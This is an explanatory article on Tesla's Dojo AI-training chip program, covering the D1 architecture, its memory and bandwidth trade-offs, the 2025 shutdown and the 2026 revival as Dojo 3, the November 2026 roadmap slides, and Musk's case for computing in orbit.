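# Tesla's Dojo 3 training chip and the plan to run it in space

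## Tesla's Dojo program from 2019 to its revival in 2026

Dojo is Tesla's program to design its own chips and computers for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. Elon Musk, the carmaker's chief executive, first mentioned it publicly in April 2019. Tesla showed the first Dojo chip, the D1, in August 2021 and began producing computers built around it in July 2023. Musk shut the program down in August 2025, then restarted it in January 2026 with the new aim of running the third generation, Dojo 3, in orbit. By then, Tesla had used only first-generation Dojo hardware, all of it on the ground.

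### Training on driving video

Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance system Tesla sells, uses neural networks to interpret images from the car's cameras. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples and adjusts the parameters until the answers are right. Tesla's examples are video clips from its cars on the road. One training set from 2021 held a million ten-second clips, with six billion labels for objects, their distance and their speed, and filled 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes).

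This process of correction is called training, and it runs in rounds. In each round, the network makes guesses about a batch of clips, and the computer compares them with the labels. The computer then works backward through the chain to find how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It has to keep the intermediate results of the forward run until the backward run has used them, so training needs far more memory than storing the parameters alone. One chip would also be much too slow, so thousands share the work. Each handles part of the clips or part of the network, and they must pool their corrections before the next round can start.

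Inference means using the trained network. The parameters stay fixed and data passes through the network only in the forward direction. In a car, a small battery-powered computer runs inference. Tesla also designs its own inference chips, currently the AI4, with the AI5 and AI6 to follow, while Dojo was a separate line of chips for training.

Before Dojo, Tesla trained its networks on Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), and its largest cluster held 5,760 of them in mid-2021. Cost was part of the case for an in-house chip. When program leader Ganesh Venkataramanan presented the D1 in August 2021, he promised four times the performance at the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt and a machine a fifth of the size. He did not name the machine he was comparing it with, according to TweakTown's transcript of the talk.

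Supply mattered at least as much. In July 2023 Musk said on an earnings call that Tesla might do without Dojo if Nvidia could supply all the GPUs Tesla wanted (Fortune, 2023), but that Nvidia had too many other customers. In October 2022 he had said he was not sure Dojo would beat Nvidia's off-the-shelf chips. If a company cannot buy enough of the best chip on the market, an in-house chip that only equals it is still worth having, provided it arrives in time.

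### From processor core to cabinet

Venkataramanan said that adding arithmetic units to existing training computers is easy, but adding bandwidth (how much data moves per second) is very difficult, and cutting latency (how long the data takes to arrive) is extremely difficult. His team therefore started with the wires. They drew a box as wide as the farthest distance a signal can travel in one tick of a clock running at two billion ticks a second, and filled it with as many wires as would fit. They put the arithmetic units underneath, then added a block of memory and a programmable core to control it all. The result, which Tesla calls a training node, performs about a trillion operations a second, or one teraflop.

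The node's memory is SRAM, which sits on the processor chip. SRAM is very fast but needs a lot of silicon for each byte. *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, a set of slides by Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma for the 2022 Hot Chips conference, lists 1.25 megabytes of SRAM per node, which the core can read at 400 gigabytes a second. An ordinary processor automatically fetches data from wherever it is stored and keeps copies consistent. Tesla's engineers left out most of the machinery for this because it scales poorly to a million cores. A node computes on data in its own SRAM, and the program must explicitly request a transfer if the data is in another node.

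A D1 chip consists of 354 of these nodes in a flat grid. Each node can pass data to its neighbors on four sides in one clock cycle. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, manufactured the D1 in its 7-nanometer process, and the chip measures 645 square millimeters. Talpes and colleagues rated it at 362 teraflops for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most of training, and at only 22 teraflops for 32-bit numbers. The chip has 576 data channels along its rim, which carry two terabytes a second across each edge. Venkataramanan said its total bandwidth was more than twice that of the best network-switch chips of the day.

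Tesla mounted 25 tested D1 chips in a five-by-five grid on a single carrier about 20 centimeters across, with 40 smaller chips for input and output. The usual method is to package each chip separately and solder it to a circuit board, which makes the links between chips much slower than the wires inside them. Data moves sideways through Tesla's tile, while power enters and heat leaves vertically, so neither interferes with the links. A tile delivers nine petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops), holds 11 gigabytes of SRAM and draws 15 kilowatts. ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo AI Tile Microarchitecture* puts that at roughly 600 watts per D1, less whatever the input and output chips use.

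Within the tile, neighboring D1 chips exchange two terabytes a second. At the tile's edge, each chip exchanges 900 gigabytes a second, or 4.5 terabytes for the five chips along one side. *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, the companion talk by Chang, Kurian and colleagues at the same conference, gave nine terabytes a second for the link between two tiles and 36 for all four sides. These figures are exactly double, most likely because they count traffic in both directions. By either count, a tile's outer links run at about half the speed of its inner ones. Talpes and colleagues claimed ten times the link bandwidth of typical distributed computers.

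Six tiles make a tray. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, wrote in its account of Tesla's September 2022 presentation that a tray is 75 millimeters high, weighs 135 kilograms and draws 100 kilowatts. Two trays fill a cabinet, and ten cabinets form an ExaPOD, which has 3,000 D1 chips and slightly more than one exaflop (a million teraflops) of computing power. The table's power figures for the cabinet and the ExaPOD come from multiplying the tray's figure by the number of trays.

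| Level | Contents | Compute (16- or 8-bit) | SRAM | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | one processor core | 1 teraflop | 1.25 MB | |
| D1 chip | 354 nodes | 362 teraflops | 440 MB | up to 600 W |
| Tile | 25 D1 chips | 9 petaflops | 11 GB | 15 kW |
| Tray | 6 tiles | 54 petaflops | 66 GB | 100 kW |
| Cabinet | 2 trays | 108 petaflops | 132 GB | 200 kW |
| ExaPOD | 10 cabinets | 1.1 exaflops | 1.3 TB | 2 MW |

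Such density makes the chips difficult to power and cool. Musk had called this problem "hard" in August 2020, when he thought the first version was about a year away. Tesla engineer Rajiv Kurian said in 2022 that a single cabinet needs as much power and cooling as a row of standard racks. The company had to design its own coolant distribution unit. In load tests that year, Tesla drew more than two megawatts, about what one ExaPOD uses, before the local substation tripped and the city called the company, Data Center Dynamics reported.

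### Fast links and scarce memory

Fast links give programmers more ways to divide a network among chips. Splitting the clips among chips is easy, since each chip works alone until the corrections are combined at the end of the round. Splitting a single layer of the network is harder, because the chips must constantly exchange partial results, and on ordinary hardware the slow links cancel the gain. Venkataramanan said that this kind of splitting had so far been limited to a single chip, but that on Dojo it could extend across a tile and beyond.

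The design was short of memory. The D1 has no memory chips attached to it, only its own 440 megabytes, and a full ExaPOD has 1.3 terabytes of SRAM for more than an exaflop of compute. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would take up one terabyte, before counting the intermediate results that training has to keep. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*, published in 2021 soon after the unveiling, called the design "woefully unequipped" for the performance Tesla wanted. The same analysis explained Tesla's own 8-bit number format, CFP8, as a response to the shortage, since 8-bit numbers take half the space of 16-bit ones.

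Tesla worked around this with a second custom chip, the Dojo Interface Processor, on cards at the outer edge of the grid of tiles. Each card carries 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed beside a processor. Five cards serve one edge of a tile, and a tray has twenty. The cards give an ExaPOD about 13 terabytes of HBM, ten times its SRAM.

The cards hold a decent amount of data but supply it slowly relative to the tiles' computing speed. Each card's memory delivers 800 gigabytes a second, so the twenty cards of a tray supply 16 terabytes a second to tiles that can perform 54 petaflops, or about one byte for every 3,400 operations. A node reading its own SRAM gets a byte for every two or three operations. The software therefore has to fetch each parameter from the cards as rarely as possible and use it many times after each fetch.

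Chang and colleagues gave the example of a two-layer network running on four tiles. The cards hold the parameters, and at the start of the training run the software distributes them so that the tiles together hold exactly one copy. It also gives each tile a quarter of the input. Just before the first layer runs, the links between tiles copy that layer's parameters to all four, and each tile processes its quarter of the input. Meanwhile, the second layer's parameters are already being sent. That layer suits a different division, so each tile receives only half of it. The tiles then discard the copies they no longer need, which frees SRAM, and add up their partial results for the second layer over the links.

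Tesla's design therefore used more bandwidth to reduce the storage it needed. This works well when each parameter is used in many calculations each time it is loaded, as in the example's convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every position in an image. It works much less well for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. SemiAnalysis (2023) judged the architecture "great for Tesla's unique use case" but not useful for language models, whose speed depends heavily on how quickly memory can supply data.

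The flat grid handled long distances poorly because a message crossing the system might need about 30 steps, each taking up capacity that other traffic could use. Tesla gave the interface cards a second connection through an ordinary Ethernet switch, which cut the trip to about four steps but at a much lower data rate. Talpes and colleagues advised programmers to keep nearly all traffic local and to send across the whole system only what every node needs, such as the pooled corrections.

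Loading video was another bottleneck. Compressed video stores a complete picture only occasionally and records the changes in between, so to read a random frame, the computer must decode, on average, half the frames from one complete picture to the next, for each camera. One host computer could supply data fast enough for two of Tesla's models but not for a third, so Tesla added a pool of computers just to prepare data, according to ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34*. By 2024 the pool had more processor cores than the main hosts. Quinnell (2024), in *Tesla Transport Protocol over Ethernet (TTPoE)*, listed 61,440 in the pool and 40,960 in the hosts.

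After the shutdown, XPU.pub (2025) compared the tile to Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, which have similar benefits and similar limits on memory and data input. It left open whether the interface cards were a kludge, a hack or groundbreaking engineering. The cards worked well enough for Tesla to train networks on the machine, but they required Tesla to develop a second chip and a private network protocol, which buyers of Nvidia's systems do not have to do.

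### Targets and installed hardware

The first working tile reached Tesla a week before the August 2021 presentation and ran a small language model on a test bench with limited cooling. A year later, Musk wrote that Tesla would phase Dojo in and "won't need to buy as many incremental GPUs next year." In September 2022, Tesla had one cabinet installed and was building a tile a day, according to aggregoctt's *Tesla's Dojo, a timeline*. Electrek reported that Tesla expected its first complete ExaPOD in the first quarter of 2023 and planned seven in Palo Alto. At a tile a day, the 120 tiles for one ExaPOD would take four months, which was consistent with the first-quarter target, but the tiles for all seven would take more than two years.

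Dojo production began late, in July 2023. SemiAnalysis wrote that Tesla should have ramped up production several times during 2022 but never did, because of problems with the silicon and the system. In its *Q2 2023 Update* (2023), Tesla said it hoped Dojo would satisfy its "immense neural net training needs."

The best-known Dojo target came from a chart in the same document, headed "Internal projection of Dojo compute power." According to SlashGear's *Tesla's Dojo Supercomputer Begins Production To Train Autopilot Worthy Of Its Name*, the chart projected that Dojo would be among the world's five most powerful supercomputers by early 2024 and reach 100 exaflops by October of that year. SlashGear compared this with the 1.194 exaflops of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer. The two figures are not directly comparable because the supercomputer ranking counts 64-bit arithmetic and Tesla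 counts 16-bit or 8-bit.

It is also unclear what the 100 exaflops covered. The chart's heading names only Dojo, and Byrne, in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, also took the target to be for Dojo alone, with 13 exaflops by the end of 2023 and 100 a year later, equivalent to more than 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But on the earnings call, Musk gave 100 exaflops as the total for Dojo and Nvidia hardware together, and did not say which benchmark he meant, as Data Center Dynamics noted. To reach 100 exaflops with Dojo alone, Tesla would have needed about 90 ExaPODs, some 275,000 D1 chips, and more than 180 megawatts.

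Even so, Morgan Stanley's analysts thought Dojo might add $500 billion to Tesla's market value. Ludlow and Gurman (2023) reported in *Tesla's push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value* that Venkataramanan left in November 2023 after five years in charge. Peter Bannon, the chip architect responsible for Tesla's custom silicon, later headed the program.

In January 2024 Musk called Dojo "a long shot worth taking because the payoff is potentially very high," as quoted in Sustainable Tech Partner's *Tesla AI Strategy*. He stressed that success was not probable, but said Dojo was already running training jobs. In July 2024 he promised to put more effort into Dojo, citing the price of Nvidia's GPUs, and expected the D1 machines to match about 8,000 H100s by the end of the year. He described this as "not massive, but not trivial either," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's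 *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster*.

The firmest figure for what Tesla built comes from Quinnell, who led the work on Dojo's network. At Hot Chips in August 2024, he described a "Dojo Engineering System" capable of four exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which is roughly four ExaPODs or 12,000 D1 chips. He said it had executed real training runs and that Tesla had deployed the results in FSD. Dojo was therefore a working training computer, but it had only about 4% of the 100 exaflops projected for October 2024.

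Musk's 8,000 H100s would have helped, though how much depends on how their computing power is measured. At Byrne's rate, which uses the H100's highest low-precision rating, they provide about 32 exaflops. In 16-bit arithmetic, Quinnell's measure, they provide about eight.

If the target was for Dojo and Nvidia hardware combined, Tesla may well have reached it. Tesla had 35,000 H100s installed by April 2024, according to Sustainable Tech Partner. At Byrne's rate, those chips provide 140 exaflops. But Tesla would have reached the target by buying from Nvidia, and Dojo was supposed to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

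### The shutdown in August 2025

Dojo 2, a second cluster with a second-generation chip, was supposed to close the gap. In July 2025 Musk still expected it to be running "at scale" in 2026, with the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. The program ended less than 20 days later, by Red Hot Cyber's count.

Bloomberg reported the news in *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort* (2025), which Bloomberg Law carried on 8 August. People familiar with the matter said that Musk had ordered the effort shut down, that Bannon was leaving and that the remaining staff would move to other computing projects at Tesla. About 20 team members had recently left for DensityAI, a new company developing chips and software for AI data centers. According to EVMagz, Venkataramanan founded the company with two other former Tesla engineers, Bill Chang and Ben Floering. Chang had helped present the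 Dojo system at Hot Chips.

Musk confirmed the closure. He wrote on X that it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two quite different chip designs when the AI5, the AI6 and their successors would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training." Two days later he added that all paths had converged on the AI6 and that "Dojo 2 was now an evolutionary dead end." BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end* includes the post. Tesla would rely more on Nvidia and AMD for training capacity, and Samsung would manufacture its chips.

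Electrek (2025) accepted at most part of the explanation. It asked why Bannon, who had been in charge of both the training chip and the AI6, would leave if the AI6 was so good that it made Dojo pointless.

The timing also suggests that the decision was not purely technical. Musk was still promising the chip in July and dropped it in August, and engineers do not usually discover within three weeks that two chip designs have converged. Still, his argument about resources is sound whatever prompted the decision. A company that has just lost 20 chip engineers and the head of its silicon group has good reason to stop developing two architectures at once and keep the one it needs for its cars. Perhaps the departures forced the choice and the AI6 made it easier to accept, but nobody outside Tesla has shown which came first.

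### The changing meaning of "Dojo 3"

Musk was using the name Dojo 3 before the shutdown. In January 2024, in the remarks where he called Dojo a long shot, he also mentioned plans for "Dojo 1.5, Dojo 2, Dojo 3, and whatnot." At that point the name referred to a later member of the family that began with the D1.

On 8 August 2025, Musk wrote that in a large computer cluster it would make sense to put many AI5 or AI6 chips on one board, for inference or training, because this would reduce the cost and complexity of the network cabling "by a few orders of magnitude," and added, "One could call that Dojo 3, I suppose" (post reproduced in Grabien, 2025). On 10 August he narrowed this to the AI6 and said that Dojo 3 "arguably lives on" as a large number of these chips on a single board. Both phrasings read more like a consolation than a product plan. Dojo 3 now meant a way of mounting chips that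 Tesla was developing for cars and robots anyway, and no longer a chip of its own.

Five months later, on 18 January 2026, Musk gave Dojo another meaning in a post listing the purpose of each generation of Tesla's chips. He said the AI4 would make self-driving much safer than a human driver, the AI5 would make the cars "almost perfect" and improve Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and the AI6 would serve Optimus and data centers. The list ended with "AI7/Dojo3 will be space-based AI compute," as quoted in TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"* (2026).

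Musk said Tesla was restarting Dojo because the AI5 design was "in good shape," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Reboots Tesla's Dojo Chip With Shift to Space-Based AI*. This fits the argument from August. If Tesla had stopped Dojo because it could not staff two designs, finishing one would free people for the other. Musk also called for recruits, promising them work on what he said would become the highest-volume chip in the world.

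The list reversed the August definition by placing boards full of AI6 chips under the AI6 itself, for "data centers," and making Dojo 3 a separate item again. TechNews (2026) concluded that the AI6 would take over Dojo's old role of training on the ground, leaving Dojo 3 only for space. That is a reasonable inference, but it is based on one line per chip. The slash in "AI7/Dojo3" is also ambiguous. TechSpot and TechNews both took it to mean one chip with two names, but it could also mean two related designs with the same destination.

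In that line, Musk also did not specify training. Dojo had been Tesla's training program from the beginning, but "AI compute" also covers inference, which places very different demands on memory and on the links between chips. On how Tesla would make the chip, TechNews cited only earlier Korean press reports of a chip named D3, which Samsung would manufacture and Intel would package.

Dojo 3 came up again in April 2026, when Tesla taped out the AI5, sending the finished design to the factory for a first production run. The engineers who had been finishing the AI5 could then begin moving to other chips, as the Dojo 3 restart required.

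## What the November 2026 roadmap says about Dojo 3

Dojo 3 next appeared in early November 2026, on slides showing the AI chips Tesla plans to build. The slides call it D3 and show a training accelerator that combines stacked HBM with several chiplets, which are small chips that work together as one larger chip in a shared package. The slides give more detail about the hardware than Musk did in January, but published accounts of them give no figures for D3's speed, memory size or power draw.

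### Where the slides came from

The accounts go back to Anton Shilov's 6 November article for Tom's Hardware, *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. Shilov wrote that Tesla had disclosed a revamped roadmap, and he credited the images to Tesla. He also quoted a post on X whose writer had noticed new chip names in "this latest presentation." ServerNews retold the story in Russian the next day in *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), and 凤凰网 retold it in Chinese on 8 November in *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026). Neither retelling names a speaker, an event or a place, or cites a document or a comment from Tesla. It remains unclear who showed the slides, where and when, and whether Tesla released them itself.

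The retellings also differ in how firmly they attribute the slides to Tesla. ServerNews treats them as a Tesla announcement. The headline on 凤凰网, a Chinese news portal, uses a verb that can mean "leaked," and the article refers to an "alleged" Tesla slide when discussing a mistake in it. The slide lists the AI4, Tesla's current car chip, as made in a 5-nanometer-class process, while according to the article Samsung makes it in a 7-nanometer-class process. Tesla should know how its own chip is made, so the mistake is weak evidence against the slides being genuine, though people do make such mistakes in presentations.

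Much of the slides' content matches what Musk had already said, which supports their authenticity. They show two manufacturers for the AI5 and a 40-fold gain over the AI4, a figure that was already in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. However, an outsider could have copied all this, and the new material, on D3's packaging and memory, can't be checked against any earlier statement. The slides are probably genuine, but the details of D3 come from only one article.

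The slides rename the AI4, AI5 and AI6 SI4, SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence," and Musk has said SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI. The names follow an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" without changing the legal definition, as *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains.

### Statements, inferences and gaps

ServerNews has the fullest account of the D3 entry. The table sorts its claims and Musk's January remark by who made them.

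| Subject | What the accounts contain | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | accelerator for training | stated |
| Construction | chiplets, with 2.5D and 3D packaging | stated |
| Type of memory | stacked HBM | stated |
| Priorities | footprint, training and scale | stated, but the first word is uncertain |
| Use in space | yes | stated by Musk in January; less certain for the slides |
| Radiation hardening | for at least some versions | inferred by reporters |
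| Computing power, memory size, manufacturing process, date | nothing | not given |
| Power draw, cooling, orbit, launch | nothing | not given |

The roadmap calls Dojo 3 a training accelerator, whereas Musk had not said in January whether the chip was for training. Tesla could still use it to run trained models (inference), since training a network includes the forward pass that inference requires. But Tesla would have little reason to call it a training accelerator if it wanted only to run inference in orbit.

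The roadmap also shows that D3 is a separate design again, not the board full of AI6 chips that Musk called Dojo 3 in August 2025. D3 has HBM, and the AI6 most likely does not, according to 凤凰网, because HBM would make a car chip more expensive. Tesla is therefore back to developing two kinds of chip at once, which Musk, when he closed the program, had said made no sense.

It is still unclear whether D3 is also the AI7. Musk wrote "AI7/Dojo3" in January, but the accounts of the slides don't mention an AI7. 新浪网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026) reports that in early December he named the AI6 and AI7 as possible successors to the AI5, in a passage about chips for cars. This suggests that the AI7 and D3 are separate designs, since a car has little use for a training accelerator, but Musk may just have been listing the next numbers in the series.

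Tesla has other chips for training on the ground. Musk said on 22 November that the first AI5 chips would go to Optimus robots and Tesla's AI training clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw* (2026). This fits TechNews' conclusion in January that Dojo 3 was meant only for orbit, although Tesla has never ruled out using D3 on the ground.

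The first item on the list of priorities may be mistranslated. ServerNews quotes the list in Russian, where the item literally means "occupied space," or footprint. If the English slide says only "space," Tesla may have meant outer space. That would explain why Tom's Hardware could announce in its headline that Dojo 3 was "headed to space," while ServerNews says only that D3 will "apparently" be optimized for conditions there. If Tesla did mean footprint, the item doesn't point to orbit, because a small footprint is as useful in a data center as on a satellite, and Tesla was already advertising it for the first Dojo in 2021. Musk had already named space as the destination in January, so the uncertainty is only about whether the slides themselves mention it.

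The claim that Tesla will harden the chip against radiation is inferred from its intended use in orbit, and has even less basis in anything Tesla has said. A chip in orbit must withstand radiation, but a company can also protect ordinary chips with shielding, or use software to detect and repair the errors radiation causes. ServerNews limits the inference to "at least" some versions of the device, which would allow for an unhardened D3 on the ground.

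The last row of the table matters most for the space plan. A satellite's designers need to know how much power a chip draws before they can size the solar panels and radiators, which largely determine the mass to launch. The accounts of the slides contain nothing about power, panels, radiators or mass, nor about a satellite or SpaceX's part in the project. The slides support the claim that Tesla is planning a training chip, and perhaps that the chip is meant for space, but they do not include a plan for operating it there.

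### From on-chip SRAM to stacked HBM

The D1 kept its working data in SRAM on the processor. Talpes defended this choice when he presented the design in 2022. "The defining goal of our application is scalability," he said, as quoted in Not Tesla App's *A look at Tesla's Dojo supercomputer shared at Hot Chips 34*, and he named fast SRAM spread across the whole machine as one way to achieve it. D3 would instead follow other makers of AI chips, which, as Byrne noted, put less memory on the processor and gave it a fast connection to a large amount of memory next to it, usually HBM.

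An SRAM cell normally stores a bit using six transistors that hold each other in one of two states. HBM uses DRAM cells, each with one transistor and a tiny capacitor that holds or lacks a charge. DRAM cells are much smaller, and memory makers stack the chips eight or more high, with vertical wires running through the silicon. Recent manufacturing processes have also shrunk SRAM cells only a little, while shrinking logic circuits much more. A new D1 in a modern process would therefore have far more computing power per square millimeter, but not much more memory.

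Nvidia's H100 gives an idea of what HBM offers, although D3 will presumably use a newer generation. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, about 180 times the D1's 440 megabytes and slightly more than the SRAM of seven complete tiles. Suppose Tesla wants to train a model with ten billion parameters. A common method needs about 16 bytes for each one:

- 2 bytes for the parameter in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its current correction
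- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past corrections

That makes 160 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. Two H100s can hold this much. Holding it in SRAM alone would take 364 D1 chips, or almost 15 tiles. The first Dojo had its HBM on the interface cards, away from the processors. D3 would have the HBM in the same package as the processor, so Tesla could drop the cards and the special chip on them.

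Tesla gives up memory bandwidth. The 354 nodes of a D1 can together read about 140 terabytes a second from their SRAM, while the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its HBM. The three arrangements have the following memory bandwidth relative to their computing power in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Source of the data | Operations the chip can perform per byte received |
|---|---|
| D1, from its own SRAM | 2 to 3 |
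| H100, from its HBM | about 300 |
| First Dojo, from the interface cards | about 3,400 |

A lower number is better, because the chip then has to reuse each byte less often to stay busy. How often it can reuse a byte depends on the workload. In a language model, the chip uses each 16-bit (two-byte) parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or part of a word). With a batch of *n* tokens, it performs 2*n* operations for two bytes, or *n* operations per byte. So an H100 needs batches of about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the first Dojo needed about 3,400 when it fetched parameters from the cards.

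Training handles thousands of tokens or more at a time, so HBM is fast enough for most of it. SRAM has a large advantage in inference for a single user, where the model produces one token at a time and the chip must read all the parameters for each. If D3 is for training, as stated in the slides, Tesla is giving up speed where it matters least. The D3 processor will still contain some SRAM for the data it is working on, as do processors from Nvidia and other competitors.

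HBM makes a satellite harder to cool in two ways. First, moving a bit from HBM to the processor takes roughly four picojoules (trillionths of a joule), much more than reading it from SRAM a fraction of a millimeter away. At the H100's full memory speed, this comes to about 100 watts for memory traffic alone. Second, HBM is a type of DRAM, which stores data as charge in capacitors. The charge leaks away, faster when the chip is hot, so the memory must keep rewriting its contents. The HBM next to a processor therefore limits how warm the whole package can run. This matters in a satellite because a hot radiator sheds more heat than a cool one of the same size.

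Packaging was the hard part of the first Dojo, which put 25 chips on one carrier, and D3's packaging would be hard in a different way. An HBM stack has more than a thousand data wires, too many and too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Manufacturers therefore place the stacks and the processor side by side on a layer with very fine wiring, which is called 2.5D packaging. In 3D packaging, they put one chip on top of another. This shortens the wires further, but heat from the lower chip may have to pass through the upper one, and power for the upper chip has to pass through the lower one.

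Chiplets are easier to make without defects than one large chip. Suppose a factory's wafers have an average of one fatal defect per ten square centimeters, scattered at random. A chip the size of the D1, at 645 square millimeters, then has a 52% chance of being free of defects, while a chip a quarter of that size has an 85% chance. The manufacturer tests the small chips first and joins only the good ones. But each joining step can fail. If a package has four processor chiplets and eight HBM stacks, and each is attached correctly 99% of the time, about 11% of packages will have a fault, possibly after Tesla has paid for all the parts. These rates are illustrative, and the accounts of the slides do not include the number of chiplets or stacks in D3.

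The roadmap also doesn't specify what Tesla would stack in 3D. It could be processor chiplets on top of each other, memory on a processor, or nothing beyond the HBM, which is itself a stack. AMD's MI300, a data center chip that went on sale in 2023, already combines chiplets, 2.5D and 3D packaging, and HBM. So D3's stated design is close to the current standard for training accelerators and contains nothing specific to space.

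The description includes no equivalent of the D1's best feature, its fast links between chips. "Scale" may refer to such links, but the accounts do not describe how one D3 package would connect to the next. With HBM, Tesla needs fewer chips to hold a model, so it can use slower links than before, but it would still need good links to train any model that does not fit in one package.

### The AI5 and AI6 claims

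The roadmap gives more figures for the car and robot chips than for Dojo 3. It uses the AI4 as the baseline, but Tesla has never officially published that chip's computing power, memory or power draw, so reporters have estimated them. In the table, TOPS means trillions of operations per second.

| | AI4 | AI5 | AI6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed performance | baseline | 40 times AI4 | 80 times AI4 |
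| Reporters' estimate | 216 to 576 TOPS | 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS | 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS |
| Memory | 16 GB, presumed | 6 times AI4, or 96 GB | 9 times AI4, or 144 GB |
| Manufacturer and process class | Samsung, 7 nm (5 nm on the slide) | TSMC, 3 nm, and Samsung, 2 nm | Samsung, 2 nm |
| Packaging | conventional, single chip | several chips in one module | several chips in one module |

The estimates start from the older HW3 chip, officially rated at 72 TOPS. Musk once said that its successor, the AI4, was three to eight times as powerful, which gives 216 to 576 TOPS. Multiplying those figures by 80 gives the range for the AI6. Most of the uncertainty comes from Musk's "three to eight" range, and the data format is also unknown.

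新浪网's figures provide a check on the baseline. They put the AI4 at about 500 TOPS and 32 gigabytes of memory, and HW3 at 144 TOPS. These must be figures for a car's computer, which has two chips, because 144 is twice the 72 TOPS of a single HW3 chip. One AI4 chip therefore has about 250 TOPS and 16 gigabytes. The memory matches the reporters' assumption, and the computing power is near the bottom of their range.

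The 40-fold claim for the AI5 needs a larger correction. According to 凤凰网, Musk breaks it down into eight times the computing power and a fivefold gain from optimizing the silicon. Only the eightfold gain belongs in a TOPS figure. The fivefold gain presumably comes from circuits built for particular steps in Tesla's networks, which would make the networks run faster without increasing the number of basic operations the chip can do per second.

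In early December, Musk gave a much smaller figure. He said the AI5 had about ten times the AI4's raw computing power, according to EconoTimes, or five times that of two AI4 chips, according to 新浪网's account of the annual meeting. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) also reports a tenfold improvement. If the AI4 delivers 250 TOPS, a factor of eight gives 2,000 TOPS and a factor of ten gives 2,500, the same range as in an October report from Hungary, HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026). If the reporters' estimate of at least 8,640 TOPS for the AI5 refers to raw computing power, it is therefore more than three times too high.

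The AI6 estimate probably has the same error. If its factor of 80 includes the same fivefold gain, the chip has twice the raw power of the AI5, or 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS, rather than 17,280 to 46,080. This affects the articles' comparison with Nvidia's Rubin, which is rated for inference at 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers and 17.5 petaflops with 8-bit or 6-bit numbers. The top of the reporters' estimate is close to Rubin's 4-bit rating, but the corrected estimate is less than a third of its 8-bit or 6-bit rating.

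The memory figures also conflict. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Musk had announced before the slides appeared that Tesla would cut the memory of both chips, to 72 gigabytes for the AI5 and 144 for the AI6. The slides' sixfold increase would put the AI5 at 96 gigabytes. An outdated slide would not explain the difference, because the AI6 entry already matches the reduced figure. 凤凰网 also gives the AI6's increase as nine times in one place and eight in another, and only nine produces the 144 gigabytes it reports.

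Nobody can make even this rough an estimate for D3. The AI6 calculation needs a baseline and a multiple. The D1's 362 teraflops could serve as the baseline for D3, but the accounts of the roadmap contain no multiple. An engineer could also try to estimate D3's performance from the area of the chips and the manufacturing process, or from the power draw, but Tesla has given none of these. Nobody can estimate even the memory without the number of HBM stacks.

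The Rubin at least shows what D3 would have to match. In 8-bit arithmetic, one Rubin is about as fast as 48 D1 chips, or nearly two of the first Dojo's tiles. Nvidia was already shipping it in November 2026, so D3 will probably have to compete with Rubin's successors.

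## The case for computing in orbit

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, would supply the satellites that might carry Dojo 3. It has also included his AI company xAI since February 2026. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, Musk explained at length why he wants to put AI computers in orbit. The transcript appears in Patel's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*.

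Patel began by objecting that energy is only 10% to 15% of the cost of owning a data center, and that most of the rest is chips, which are hard or impossible to repair in orbit. Musk answered that "the availability of energy is the issue." He argued that AI chip production is rising sharply each year while electricity output outside China hardly grows, so at some point there won't be enough power to turn the new chips on.

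He also claimed that orbit would be the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months, and probably closer to 30, which means between August 2028 and February 2029. Either claim could be true without the other. Companies may pay extra to compute in orbit if power runs short on the ground, and they will go there even without a shortage if orbit is cheaper.

### Electricity, land and permits

Musk argued mostly from xAI's experience with Colossus 2, its data center in Memphis. A utility can take a year just to study a request for a large connection. xAI built its own power plant instead, but ran into permit trouble in Tennessee and had to put the plant a few miles away in Mississippi. Other companies that want to build gas plants have to wait for turbines, which Musk said were sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Solar would be easier to expand,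 but he said US import tariffs on panels were several hundred percent.

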